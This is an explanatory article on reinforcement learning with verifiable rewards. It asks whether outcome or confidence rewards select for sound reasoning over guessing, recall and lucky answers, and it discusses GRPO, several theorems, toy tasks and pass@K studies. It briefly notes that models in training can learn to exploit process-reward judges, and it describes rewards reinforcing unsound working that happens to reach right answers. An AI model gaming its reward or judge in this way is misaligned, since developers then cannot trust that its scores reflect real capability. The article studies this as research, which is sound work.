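# Can Rewarding Confident, Correct Answers Teach AI Models to Reason Rather Than Guess?

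## How reasoning models are rewarded, and what separates reasoning from guessing

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Developers train most of these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, each attempt is scored by a reward, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, coding and science, the reward usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct, which makes it an outcome reward. When a program can check the answer, the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

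Researchers largely agree that RLVR raises scores. They disagree about whether it strengthens reasoning, because an outcome reward doesn't measure how the model reached its answer. Some have therefore added the model's confidence to the reward, hoping to distinguish sound reasoning from lucky guesses.

Suppose a model is asked what remainder $7^{100}$ leaves when divided by 5, with the options (A) 1, (B) 2, (C) 3 and (D) 4. Three different responses choose A, and each earns a reward of 1. The first works out the answer. Since 7 leaves remainder 2, $7^{100}$ leaves the same remainder as $2^{100}$, and because $2^4 = 16$ leaves remainder 1 and 100 is a multiple of 4, that remainder is 1. The second offers a few vague sentences about large powers and picks A, which a random choice would do a quarter of the time. The third gives A because the question and its answer key were in the model's earlier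 training text.

### The training loop

Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a second neural network, trained on human preferences, to score responses. RLVR replaces that network with a fixed rule, a change that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) traces through open training recipes such as Tulu 3 and through R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets out the loop for R1-Zero, the version that the company trained by reinforcement learning alone:

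1. The model generates a group of responses to each question, with enough randomness that they differ. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question and used 32 questions per training step.
2. A program pulls the final answer out of each response and compares it with the reference answer, the known correct answer stored with the question. A match earns 1 and anything else 0. (Code runs against test cases instead, and a separate reward checks that the working sits between the right tags.)
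3. The program works out each response's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than the group's average.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model keep the changes small.

After 10,400 such steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, had gone from 15.6% to 77.9%.

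The algorithm behind steps 3 and 4 is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and which remained in use in late 2026, for instance in *Structure Over Scale* (2026). For a response with reward $r_i$, in a group whose rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the model samples eight responses to the remainder question. Three end in A (the derivation, the guess and the recalled answer) and five end in something else. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.375/0.484 ≈ −0.77. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, or word fragment, of a response, so it reinforces the vague sentences in the guess as strongly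 as the arithmetic in the derivation. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who peer-reviewed DeepSeek's paper, notes in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that tangents and dead ends on the way to a correct answer also earn the reward.

The advantage also grows as correct answers get rarer. If seven of the eight responses are right, each correct one gets +0.38; if only one is right, it gets +2.65. A lucky guess therefore has its largest effect on questions that the model mostly fails. With four options, blind guessing produces at least one correct answer in 90% of groups of eight ($1 - 0.75^8$). The advantage falls to zero only when every response in the group gets the same reward (*RePO*, 2025), and the model then learns nothing from the question.

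An alternative is a process reward, which scores each step of the working. This needs a judge, normally another trained model. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that process rewards give more detailed feedback, but that the judge can be biased and the model in training can learn to exploit it. An outcome reward is sparse but hard to exploit if the checker is sound. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because such models can be exploited.

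### How the question format affects luck

DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics data because their correctness is hard to determine, but it included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* that the teams behind two other reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, either dropped multiple-choice questions or rewrote them without options.

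Guo and colleagues model the chance that flawed reasoning still lands on the right option as

$$(1 - \lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for poor reasons, such as the others being plainly silly. Adding options shrinks only the guessing term: from 50% with two options to 25% with four and 10% with ten. Better wrong options shrink $s$. To see how much this matters, the team trained models on two-option questions, pairing the right answer with either the most or the least tempting wrong one. On a ten-option test, the model Qwen2-7B then scored 47.0% with the tempting option and 39.9% with the weak one; Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2% and 49.4%. The guess rate in training was 50% throughout, so it can't explain the gap. These are still scores for correct answers, though,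 and leave open how sound the working became.

### Reasoning, guessing, recall and lucky answers

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. This definition can be turned into three checks on a response. Is each step sound, with nothing essential missing? Would cutting or altering the working change the answer? Would the same method still succeed if the question changed?

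Here, a response counts as reasoning if it passes all three. Guessing means choosing an answer that neither the working nor memory determines. When the questions are changed, accuracy from guessing stays near what chance or crude elimination would give. Recall means giving an answer memorized in earlier training instead of deriving it. A recalled answer needs no working, and it tends to be wrong when the question changes. If the exponent in the example becomes 105, the right answer is 2, and a model that has memorized "1" gets it wrong. Recall depends on contamination, which means that the training data contains test questions or their answers. Contamination is often hard for outsiders to rule out.

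A lucky answer is a correct final answer whose written reasoning is unsound or incomplete. That includes a guess or a recalled answer with bad working attached, but a lucky answer can also come from following a false rule. Suppose a response to the original question reduces the exponent by multiples of 5 instead of 4. It turns 100 into 0, computes $7^0 = 1$, and picks A. Every line follows from the false rule, and the answer depends on the working. Changing the exponent to 105 exposes the error, because the false rule still gives 1, which is now wrong. Changing it to 102 doesn't, because both rules give 4, so a test with only one altered question can miss the error.

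Real responses contain the same kind of thing. In a physics case from *ContextRL* (2026), a model chose the correct option about two pairs of magnets after describing one pair as attracting, when the picture showed two south poles facing each other. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the lucky answers of a small model trained on outcome rewards into six kinds:

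| Fault in the working | Cases |
|---|---|
| Skipping a precondition, such as dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few tested cases | 21 |
| "Miracle Steps": the correct result appears with no valid derivation | 21 |
| An unproved assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| An error that makes no difference to the answer | 15 |

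These faults aren't equally serious. An examiner might take off a mark for an unchecked precondition, whereas a Miracle Step leaves out the solution. Estimates of how common lucky answers are therefore depend on how strict the grader is. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count a correct response as flawed if even one step is logically invalid. Using another language model as the grader, they found flaws in 20% to 40% of correct responses from three models. When they trained one model with RLVR, the share of flawed responses among correct ones stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. They also found that many automatic graders give too much weight to trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions, so I'd trust the flat trend more than the percentages.

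Mang and colleagues also tested directly for recall. They had the model answer without showing any working and checked whether the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random picks would include the right one about 6% of the time. Memory of the answers would explain the result, and Mang and colleagues think it contributes significantly. But allowing 64 candidates makes the test lenient, and a network may do part of a calculation without writing it down.

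Reasoning and recall also overlap more than the definitions suggest, because the sound derivation above uses remembered facts about powers. Kambhampati's working hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine, is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, an open question in mathematics. The model could not have recalled a finished solution, because nobody had one, but it may have reused familiar pieces of argument.

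### What confidence measures

Answer confidence is the probability that a model assigns to an answer. Researchers read it from the model's output probabilities or estimate it by sampling repeatedly, and the value depends on whether they measure it before or after the model's reasoning. In the group of eight, A came up three times, which suggests a confidence of 0.375 before reasoning. Immediately after the sound derivation, the same model's probability for A might be 0.98. Stated confidence is the figure a model writes in its response, such as "90% sure", and may not match either number.

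A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Good calibration doesn't require reasoning, since a model that guesses blindly among four options and reports 25% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated.

### Four ways to reward confident, correct reasoning

The phrase "rewarding confident, correct reasoning" covers several designs. A plain outcome reward is the 1 or 0 already described. It doesn't depend on the model's confidence, although training usually increases that confidence. A second design bases the reward on how likely the reference answer is to follow the reasoning the model wrote. A third checks the model's own answer, then adjusts the reward by how confident the model was. Some versions also penalise confident errors.

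The remaining design rewards how confidence changes during reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut off a chain of thought at intervals and make the model answer immediately from each cut. If the model already strongly favours its final answer near the start, they call its confidence premature, because it has settled on an answer before the reasoning that is supposed to produce it. Their training objective penalises high early confidence and favours a gradual rise. During training they track agreement with the reference answer, so the method needs an answer key but no labels for individual steps.

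The designs give different results on the remainder question. Suppose a model that has never seen the question starts with 0.25 confidence in A, while a model that remembers it starts at 0.98. The figures below are invented, and the last column simplifies the method to the rise in confidence from start to finish.

| Response | Plain outcome | Probability of reference answer | Correctness × confidence | Rise in confidence |
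|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation, answer A | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Vague working, guesses A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Vague working, guesses B | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalled answer A | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| False exponent rule, answer A | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Both rewards based on final confidence give the guess a lower score but treat recall like a derivation. Rewarding a rise in confidence also separates recall from derivation, but it risks penalising a model that can do an easy sum before it writes anything. None of the four rewards separates the false exponent rule from the sound derivation, because confidence reflects how settled an answer is, regardless of whether the steps behind it are sound.

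If any of these rewards selects for sound steps, it must do so indirectly, over many questions, because false rules fail more often than true ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that even the plain outcome reward selects for sound steps, and prove a theorem to that effect under stated assumptions. Kambhampati, in Science News, considers it a delusion to conclude that a model trained on outcomes alone has learned something about the process.

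Higher accuracy alone can't show which of the four designs, if any, selects for reasoning. Accuracy also rises through recall, and through sharpening, in which training concentrates a model's probability on answers it already favoured. Better evidence would come from training copies of one model under different rewards and comparing them on the three checks: whether the steps pass grading, whether the answer changes when someone cuts or alters the working, and whether the model also succeeds on questions it can't have seen.

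## What theory says about rewarding correct answers

Most theory about RLVR is about when sound reasoning earns more reward on average than the alternatives, and how strongly training responds to the difference.

### Why sound reasoning should win on average

Wen and colleagues divide a model's responses to a question by whether the chain of thought is correct, which they define as logically accurate and complete. Incorrect chains range from those with small gaps in the working to blind guesses. A correct chain leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and an incorrect one with probability $\beta$.

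The main assumption of their theorem is that $\alpha > \beta$, which they call logical coherence. They argue that the model's earlier training on huge amounts of text gives it a strong tendency to reason logically. They also assume that each group of responses is large enough for its average reward to be stable, and that it contains both right and wrong answers. Under these assumptions, responses with correct chains have a positive expected advantage in GRPO, and all other responses have a negative one.

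The proof takes four steps. Let $p$ be the share of responses with a correct chain.

1. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is $\alpha$ for a correct chain and $\beta$ for any other.
2. The average reward over all responses is therefore $\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$.
3. In a large group, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards settle near fixed values $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The expected advantage is then $(\alpha-\mu)/\sigma$ for a correct chain and $(\beta-\mu)/\sigma$ for any other.
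4. Substituting $\mu$ from step 2 gives

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Since $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the expression on the left is positive and the one on the right is negative. The average reward lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the class with the higher success rate has an above-average reward.

Suppose that 30% of the chains are sound, that sound chains succeed 90% of the time, and that unsound ones succeed 20% of the time. The mean reward is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is √(0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 0.49. The expected advantage is about +1.00 for sound chains and −0.43 for unsound ones. Individual responses look quite different from these averages:

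| Chain | Answer | Share of responses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 27% | +1.20 |
| Sound | Wrong | 3% | −0.83 |
| Unsound | Right | 14% | +1.20 |
| Unsound | Wrong | 56% | −0.83 |

About a third of the right answers here are lucky, and each still gets the full +1.20. Training discourages unsound chains only because they end in a wrong answer four times as often as in a right one. It therefore favors sound chains only on average, and less strongly as guessing gets easier. If unsound chains succeeded half the time, as blind guesses do on two-option questions, the expected advantage of a sound chain would fall from +1.00 to +0.58.

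Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of correct chains rises steadily during training. This last inference is looser than the rest of the proof because it uses a simplified update, without GRPO's clipping rule or its penalty for drifting from the earlier model. The responses also share the network's parameters, so making one more likely changes the probability of others. The theorem covers only the questions used in training, and Wen and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

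### When recall does better than reasoning

The assumption that $\alpha > \beta$ compares sound reasoning with the average of all unsound responses. That average can be low even if one unsound strategy succeeds very often. The example below uses invented figures and doesn't come from Wen and colleagues. It splits the unsound responses into guessing and recall, on a question whose answer the model has partly memorized.

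| Strategy | Share at the start | Success rate | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.82 |
| Guessing | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.58 |
| Recall | 0.10 | 0.98 | +0.98 |

Guessing and recall as a group succeed 31% of the time, compared with 90% for reasoning, so the assumption holds. The theorem's conclusion also holds, since the unsound responses as a group have an expected advantage of −0.35. But recall has the largest advantage of the three strategies, so it grows fastest relative to its size.

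If each strategy's share of responses grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its advantage, reasoning and recall both expand at first while guessing shrinks. Reasoning peaks at 64% of responses. By then recall has reached 32% and guessing has dropped to 4%, so nearly all the remaining unsound responses are recall, and $\beta$ has risen to 0.90, the same as $\alpha$. From then on the assumption fails and reasoning declines. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this decline, because it rises throughout, from 49% at the start to 90% when reasoning peaks, and then towards 98%.

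The example favours recall because the model has seen the question. On an unfamiliar question, recall would succeed only about as often as chance. If the model couldn't tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, recall would be worth using only when most of the training set was familiar. But a model that has memorised an answer may well recognise the question, and could then learn to recall answers where that works and reason elsewhere.

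RLVR can also fail to suppress a false rule, depending on the choice of training questions. The rule from the remainder example, which reduces the exponent of 7 by multiples of 5 instead of 4, gives the right remainder for only a quarter of randomly chosen exponents, so RLVR would soon make it rare. But if every exponent in the training set happened to be a multiple of 20, the false rule would always give the right remainder. It would then have the same expected advantage as a correct method that is always right, and no number of samples could distinguish the two.

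Wen and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions. A base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, may have picked up incorrect biases that happen to yield right answers, and RLVR could then reinforce them. They suggest that human feedback, or guidance from solutions the model didn't write, may be needed to correct them. They also expect $\alpha$ to rise and $\beta$ to fall during training, which would widen the gap, but the three-strategy example shows how $\beta$ can rise instead.

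### Selecting for any trait that goes with reward

Nothing in the four steps of the proof refers to logic. They work for any property that some responses have and others lack, provided that responses with the property succeed more often. In the simple growth model above, the share of responses with the property changes at the rate

$$\frac{p(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $p$ is now the share with the property, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the success rates with and without it. The property needn't cause the success. Wen and colleagues use this themselves: they replace "correct" with "long" to explain why DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer responses as its training went on. On average, they argue, a long chain is more likely to reach the right answer because it can break a problem into finer steps. They add that the same pressure may be why reasoning models write far more than they need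 to on easy problems.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, reports that it verified the framework empirically across several training pipelines. The team is mainly interested in misaligned traits, where developers would like to find and remove the pressure responsible. Apollo Research notes that discussion of how traits spread currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and proposes measurement as a shared way to test them.

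Sound reasoning is one such trait, and the share of sound chains could rise for more than one reason. Soundness might earn the reward directly, by producing right answers. Or sound chains might spread because they tend to be longer, or to state the answer in a format that the checker can read. The two explanations predict different results if someone changes the questions so that longer chains no longer earn more reward.

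### Tasks where outcome rewards do produce stepwise working

Wen and colleagues take the success rates as given. Two other teams built artificial tasks in which the rates follow from the task, then proved what training does. Both generated their questions at random, which leaves almost nothing to memorize.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find the parity of a string of bits. Each bit is +1 or −1, and the parity is the product of all of them. Flipping any single bit flips the answer, so seeing only some of the bits gives no clue to it. The training text mixed long examples, which included the running product after each bit, with short ones, which included only the final answer.

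The model learned easily from the long examples, because each step involves one multiplication, but learning to do the whole product in one step was practically impossible. After this stage it therefore either wrote out correct working or guessed at random, in about the same proportions as the long and short examples in the training text. If a quarter of the examples were long, it wrote out the working a quarter of the time. In the notation above, $\alpha$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.5, and overall accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%.

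Rewarding correct answers changes that balance quickly. The long responses make up 25% of all responses but 40% of the correct ones (0.25 out of 0.625). If the model repeatedly trains only on its own correct answers, it writes out the working 40% of the time after one round, then 57%, 73% and 84%. The odds of a long response double with every round. Even if only one response in a million were long at first, about 20 doublings would make long responses as common as short ones. Tsilivis and colleagues prove more generally that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of how rare the long examples are.

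Their experiments show the same speed. On the 50-bit task, with a quarter of the training examples long, the model's most likely response was short and still no more accurate than chance after nearly 13 million training sequences. Reinforcement learning on final answers then raised accuracy to 100% within a few updates, while responses grew from one symbol to 50. When the team switched to reinforcement learning too early, responses sometimes grew longer without becoming accurate, presumably because the model had not yet learned to do the steps reliably.

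These results support only limited conclusions about real models, for two reasons. First, the proof covers a simpler kind of network and a reward that checks the written working as well as the answer, so only the experiments test a pure outcome reward. Second, the training text already contained correct worked examples, so the model had learned the procedure by imitation. Reinforcement learning made the procedure common but did not have to discover it.

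In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove a result for a reward that depends only on the final answer. The model sees a jumbled list of the links in two separate chains of points and must name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. A guess between the two ends is right half the time. Assuming a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity, they first show that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer reliably in one step once the chains are long enough, so the model needs intermediate steps.

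A model that stays on the right chain but mostly steps backwards still reaches the correct end eventually and earns the full reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training nevertheless leads a one-layer model to walk straight along the chain, link by link, if the training set includes enough easy questions that start near the end. The training time needed grows roughly with the square of the chain length. The trained model also succeeds from starting points farther from the end than any in its training set. Without easy questions, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

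A simplified calculation with invented figures shows why easy questions matter so much. Suppose the untrained model loses its place on 10% of its steps, and is then equally likely to finish at either end. From three steps away, it keeps its place in 73% of its attempts and names the correct end in about 86%. Stepping carefully clearly improves its accuracy, so the reward can reinforce it. From 100 steps away, it keeps its place in fewer than 3 attempts out of 100,000. It is therefore right about half the time, and slightly more care barely changes the reward.

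The theorem of Wen and colleagues also applies to the long chains, because a flawless walk always succeeds and a flawed one succeeds about half the time. A flawless walk therefore has a positive expected advantage. But the model almost never produces one, even in a large group of samples, so training rarely has one to reinforce. The sign of the advantage shows which way training pushes the model, but not how long the model will take to improve.

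Ran-Milo and colleagues looked for the same effect in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model. They trained it to solve systems of equations in which some variables depend on others, rewarding the final answer and the required format. They then tested it on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Difficulty levels in training | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, evenly mixed | 96.2% |
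| 1 to 10, evenly mixed | 91.6% |

The model trained on no problems above level 10 easily beat the one trained only on level 15. Easy examples still helped in another run, where the team kept the number of levels, the share of hardest problems and the amount of training the same. But training on very easy problems alone failed. Because accuracy figures don't show how a model reached its answers, the team also had a language model inspect 100 correct solutions to a simpler version of the task. Of these, 98 traced the dependencies backwards and then computed the values forwards, one step at a time.

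The formal result is narrower, covering a one-layer network with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates one part of its input to another. It also requires the network to start with a slight preference for stepping forwards. The team's other experiments suggest that several of the remaining simplifications don't matter. But in this task, unlike in most real question sets, a shortcut that avoids following the chain earns no more reward than a coin toss.

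### The part of the reward that doesn't depend on the answer key

Real questions often allow a shortcut that works most of the time. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) analyses what training on correct answers does on such questions, using the model's distribution of final answers rather than its chains of thought. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that a sampled response ends in answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the correct answer. An outcome reward maximises $q(a^*)$, the probability that one sample is correct, which is known as pass@1.

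The analysis treats the spread of answers as a forecast, in the way that a meteorologist might give 70% to rain and 30% to dry weather. A standard measure of forecasts is the Brier score. It takes the difference between each probability and what happened (1 for the correct answer, 0 for every other), squares the differences, adds them up, and here subtracts the total from 1 so that higher is better:

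$$\text{Brier} = 1 - \left[(1-q(a^*))^2 + \sum_{a \neq a^*} q(a)^2\right]$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected score.

Multiplying out the square gives $1 - 2q(a^*) + q(a^*)^2$. The ones cancel, and the remaining squares combine into one sum over all answers:

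$$\text{Brier} = 2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2$$

Rearranging gives Fan's identity:

$$q(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Brier} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The sum on the right is the chance that two independent samples give the same answer. It grows when the model concentrates on one answer, right or wrong, and computing it doesn't require an answer key. Fan calls this half of the identity the sharpening term.

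The reward for each sampled response splits the same way. A reward $r$ of 1 or 0 equals $[r - q(a)] + q(a)$, where the bracketed term belongs to the Brier part and the final $q(a)$ to the sharpening part. The table shows this split for two of Fan's examples, with advantage defined as reward minus average reward, without GRPO's division by $\sigma$.

| Answer | Probability | Total advantage | Brier part | Sharpening part |
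|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct answer most common* | | | | |
| Correct | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.105 | +0.195 |
| Each of six wrong answers | 0.05 | −0.70 | −0.245 | −0.455 |
| *Wrong answer most common* | | | | |
| Correct | 0.15 | +0.85 | +0.99 | −0.14 |
| Most common wrong answer | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.36 | +0.21 |
| Each of seven other wrong answers | 0.05 | −0.15 | +0.09 | −0.24 |

The correct answer has probability 0.70, and six wrong answers have 0.05 each. The chance that two samples agree is 0.70² + 6 × 0.05² = 0.505, which is also the average of $q(a)$ over samples. The sharpening part of the correct answer's advantage is therefore 0.70 − 0.505 = +0.195, and the Brier part supplies the other +0.105 of the +0.30 total. Nearly two thirds of the push towards the correct answer comes from sharpening, which favours whatever the model already says most often.

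That does no harm on a question the model mostly gets right. Where a wrong answer is most common, the sharpening part favours it, but the total advantage still favours the correct answer, by +0.85 to −0.15. A model that could adjust its answers to each question separately would end up correct on both. The identity alone therefore doesn't show that outcome rewards entrench wrong answers. To show this, Fan needs questions that the model treats alike.

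### Questions the model cannot tell apart

Suppose a group of problems all look the same to the model. The usual method gives answer A, which is correct for 70% of them. The other 30% contain a subtle condition that makes B correct. Until the model learns to detect the condition, it must answer every problem with the same probabilities of A and B. It could always answer A, or match the true proportions by answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time.

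| | Always A | A 70%, B 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one sample | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Average Brier score | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over many samples | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance that 16 samples include the correct answer | 0.70 | 0.999 |

An outcome reward favours always answering A, which is correct 70% of the time, over answering in the true proportions, which is correct 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The Brier score favours the true proportions. A majority vote does equally well in both cases, because the model's most common answer is still A. But a model that always answers A never produces a correct answer to the exceptional problems (last row), so an outcome reward has no correct answers to reinforce on them, even if the model later becomes able to notice the condition.

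A reward for correct answers can therefore favour an incomplete method. As long as the exceptions look like the other problems, a model earns the most reward by applying the usual method without checking for the condition, which is the sort of skipped precondition that Mang and colleagues found among lucky answers. A model that matches the proportions by answering B on a random 30% of problems isn't reasoning either. It is guessing, although it still produces the answers from which it could later learn.

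Fan suggests that the same thing happens more loosely across a whole training set, because all questions share the model's parameters. On most questions that a model sometimes gets right, the correct answer is already its most common one. The combined update therefore mostly pushes the model to concentrate on its most common answers, even on questions where those answers are wrong. Fan's measurements on a small Qwen model fit this account but can't establish the mechanism on their own.

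The strength of the push depends on the training objective. Fan proves that any objective based only on the probability of the correct answer can be split in exactly one way into a proper scoring rule and a part that does not depend on the answer key. The table shows how much that second part rewards an answer at three levels of probability. Only the differences within a row affect training.

| Objective | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.9$ |
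|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, without division by $\sigma$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| GRPO, with division by $\sigma$ | 0.33 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Chance that at least one of 4 samples is correct | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Logarithm of the correct answer's probability | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation strengthens the sharpening, especially for answers that already dominate. Rewarding the model when any of four attempts succeeds mostly spreads probability out instead, except among rare answers. The logarithm is the only objective of this kind that neither sharpens probability nor spreads it out, but a limited number of samples can't give an unbiased estimate of its gradient, because the gradient divides by a probability that may be close to zero.

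### Removing the sharpening term

Fan's proposed remedy, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO), trains on the Brier score for about the first 80% of the run by subtracting from each response's reward the share of the other responses that gave the same answer. PSPO then gradually restores the sharpening term over the remaining 20%, so the model ends up committing to its best answers. The method needs no extra samples or trained judge.

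The eight responses to the remainder question show the effect. Three chose A, the correct answer; suppose that four chose B and one chose C. Under GRPO, B and C both have an advantage of −0.77. For a response that chose B, three of the other seven responses agree, so PSPO subtracts 3/7 from its reward of 0. For the single C it subtracts nothing. After a correction for the group average, the advantages are +0.76 for A, −0.57 for B and 0 for C. The common mistake becomes less likely and the rare one is left alone. (The correction matters, since simply subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, would bring back one seventh of the sharpening term in a group of eight.)

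So far the evidence for PSPO comes from simulations that use a small mathematical model in place of a language model. Each simulated problem had five possible answers and belonged to one of 20 classes. In each class, a "usual method" gave the right answer for between 45% and 85% of the problems. The simulations differed in how easily the model could learn features that identify the exceptions to this method. The figures below give the accuracy of one sample, followed by the chance that at least one of 16 samples is correct.

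| Features that identify exceptions | GRPO | PSPO, Brier score only | PSPO, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 / 0.645 | 0.466 / 0.903 | 0.623 / 0.708 |
| Quick to learn | 0.806 / 0.915 | 0.762 / 0.965 | 0.785 / 0.949 |
| Slow to learn | 0.769 / 0.866 | 0.723 / 0.978 | 0.754 / 0.958 |

In every simulation, PSPO left the model able to produce more of the correct answers but lost some single-sample accuracy. The loss matters less when the samples are less random. With less randomness, the two-stage version slightly beat GRPO where features were slow to learn (0.788 to 0.781) but still trailed it where they were quick to learn (0.807 to 0.815).

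The strongest result depends on how fast the model learns to identify exceptions. When it learned them ten times more slowly than it learned general preferences for particular answers, GRPO almost eliminated the correct answer in 21% of the problems where that answer was in the minority. With the Brier score alone, this happened in none of them, and the model's most common answer was right for 82.1% of problems, against 78.7% under GRPO. When the model learned both at the same speed, the two methods were nearly equal on that measure, at 82.4% and 82.2%. Fan set these speeds in advance and leaves open which case large language models resemble. Tests of PSPO on large models are still in progress.

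PSPO also has limits that larger tests wouldn't remove. It needs answers that a program can sort into groups, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than essays or proofs. If the model never samples the correct answer to a question, PSPO can make its usual mistake less likely but can't guide it towards a solution. Like GRPO, PSPO also doesn't check the reasoning behind an answer. In the example where the correct answer has a probability of 0.15, the Brier part raises the advantage of a correct response from +0.85 to +0.99, whether the response is a lucky guess or a sound derivation.

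## Evidence from many sampled answers and from graded reasoning

If RLVR only makes a model favour answers it could already produce, the base model should match the trained one when given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the two models on pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. They used values of K up to 1,024.

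### Base models catch up with more attempts

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with copies of these models that another team had trained with GRPO on a plain outcome reward. They also included two trained models that do especially well on the AIME, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. They gave the base and trained models the same prompts, without worked examples, on six benchmarks ranging from school word problems to the AIME.

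The trained models did better with one attempt. But the base models' scores rose faster as the number of attempts, K, grew, and with tens or hundreds of attempts they caught up and then overtook the trained models. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the largest base model led by about 9 points at K = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO scored nearly 30 points higher than their base models with one attempt, but the base models still overtook them at larger K. In Yue and colleagues' own training run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

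Average accuracy can rise while pass@K falls. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one in 90% of attempts and the other never, so average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, though, the base model has a 99% chance of solving each problem ($1 - 0.95^{100}$), while the trained model solves only one. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on Minerva, where training increased both the number of problems with accuracy near 100% and the number with zero accuracy.

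Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's written solutions, although this check covered only two problems. They ran the same test on distillation, in which a model learns from the worked solutions of a stronger one. The distilled model stayed well ahead of its base as K grew, so the test can detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve.

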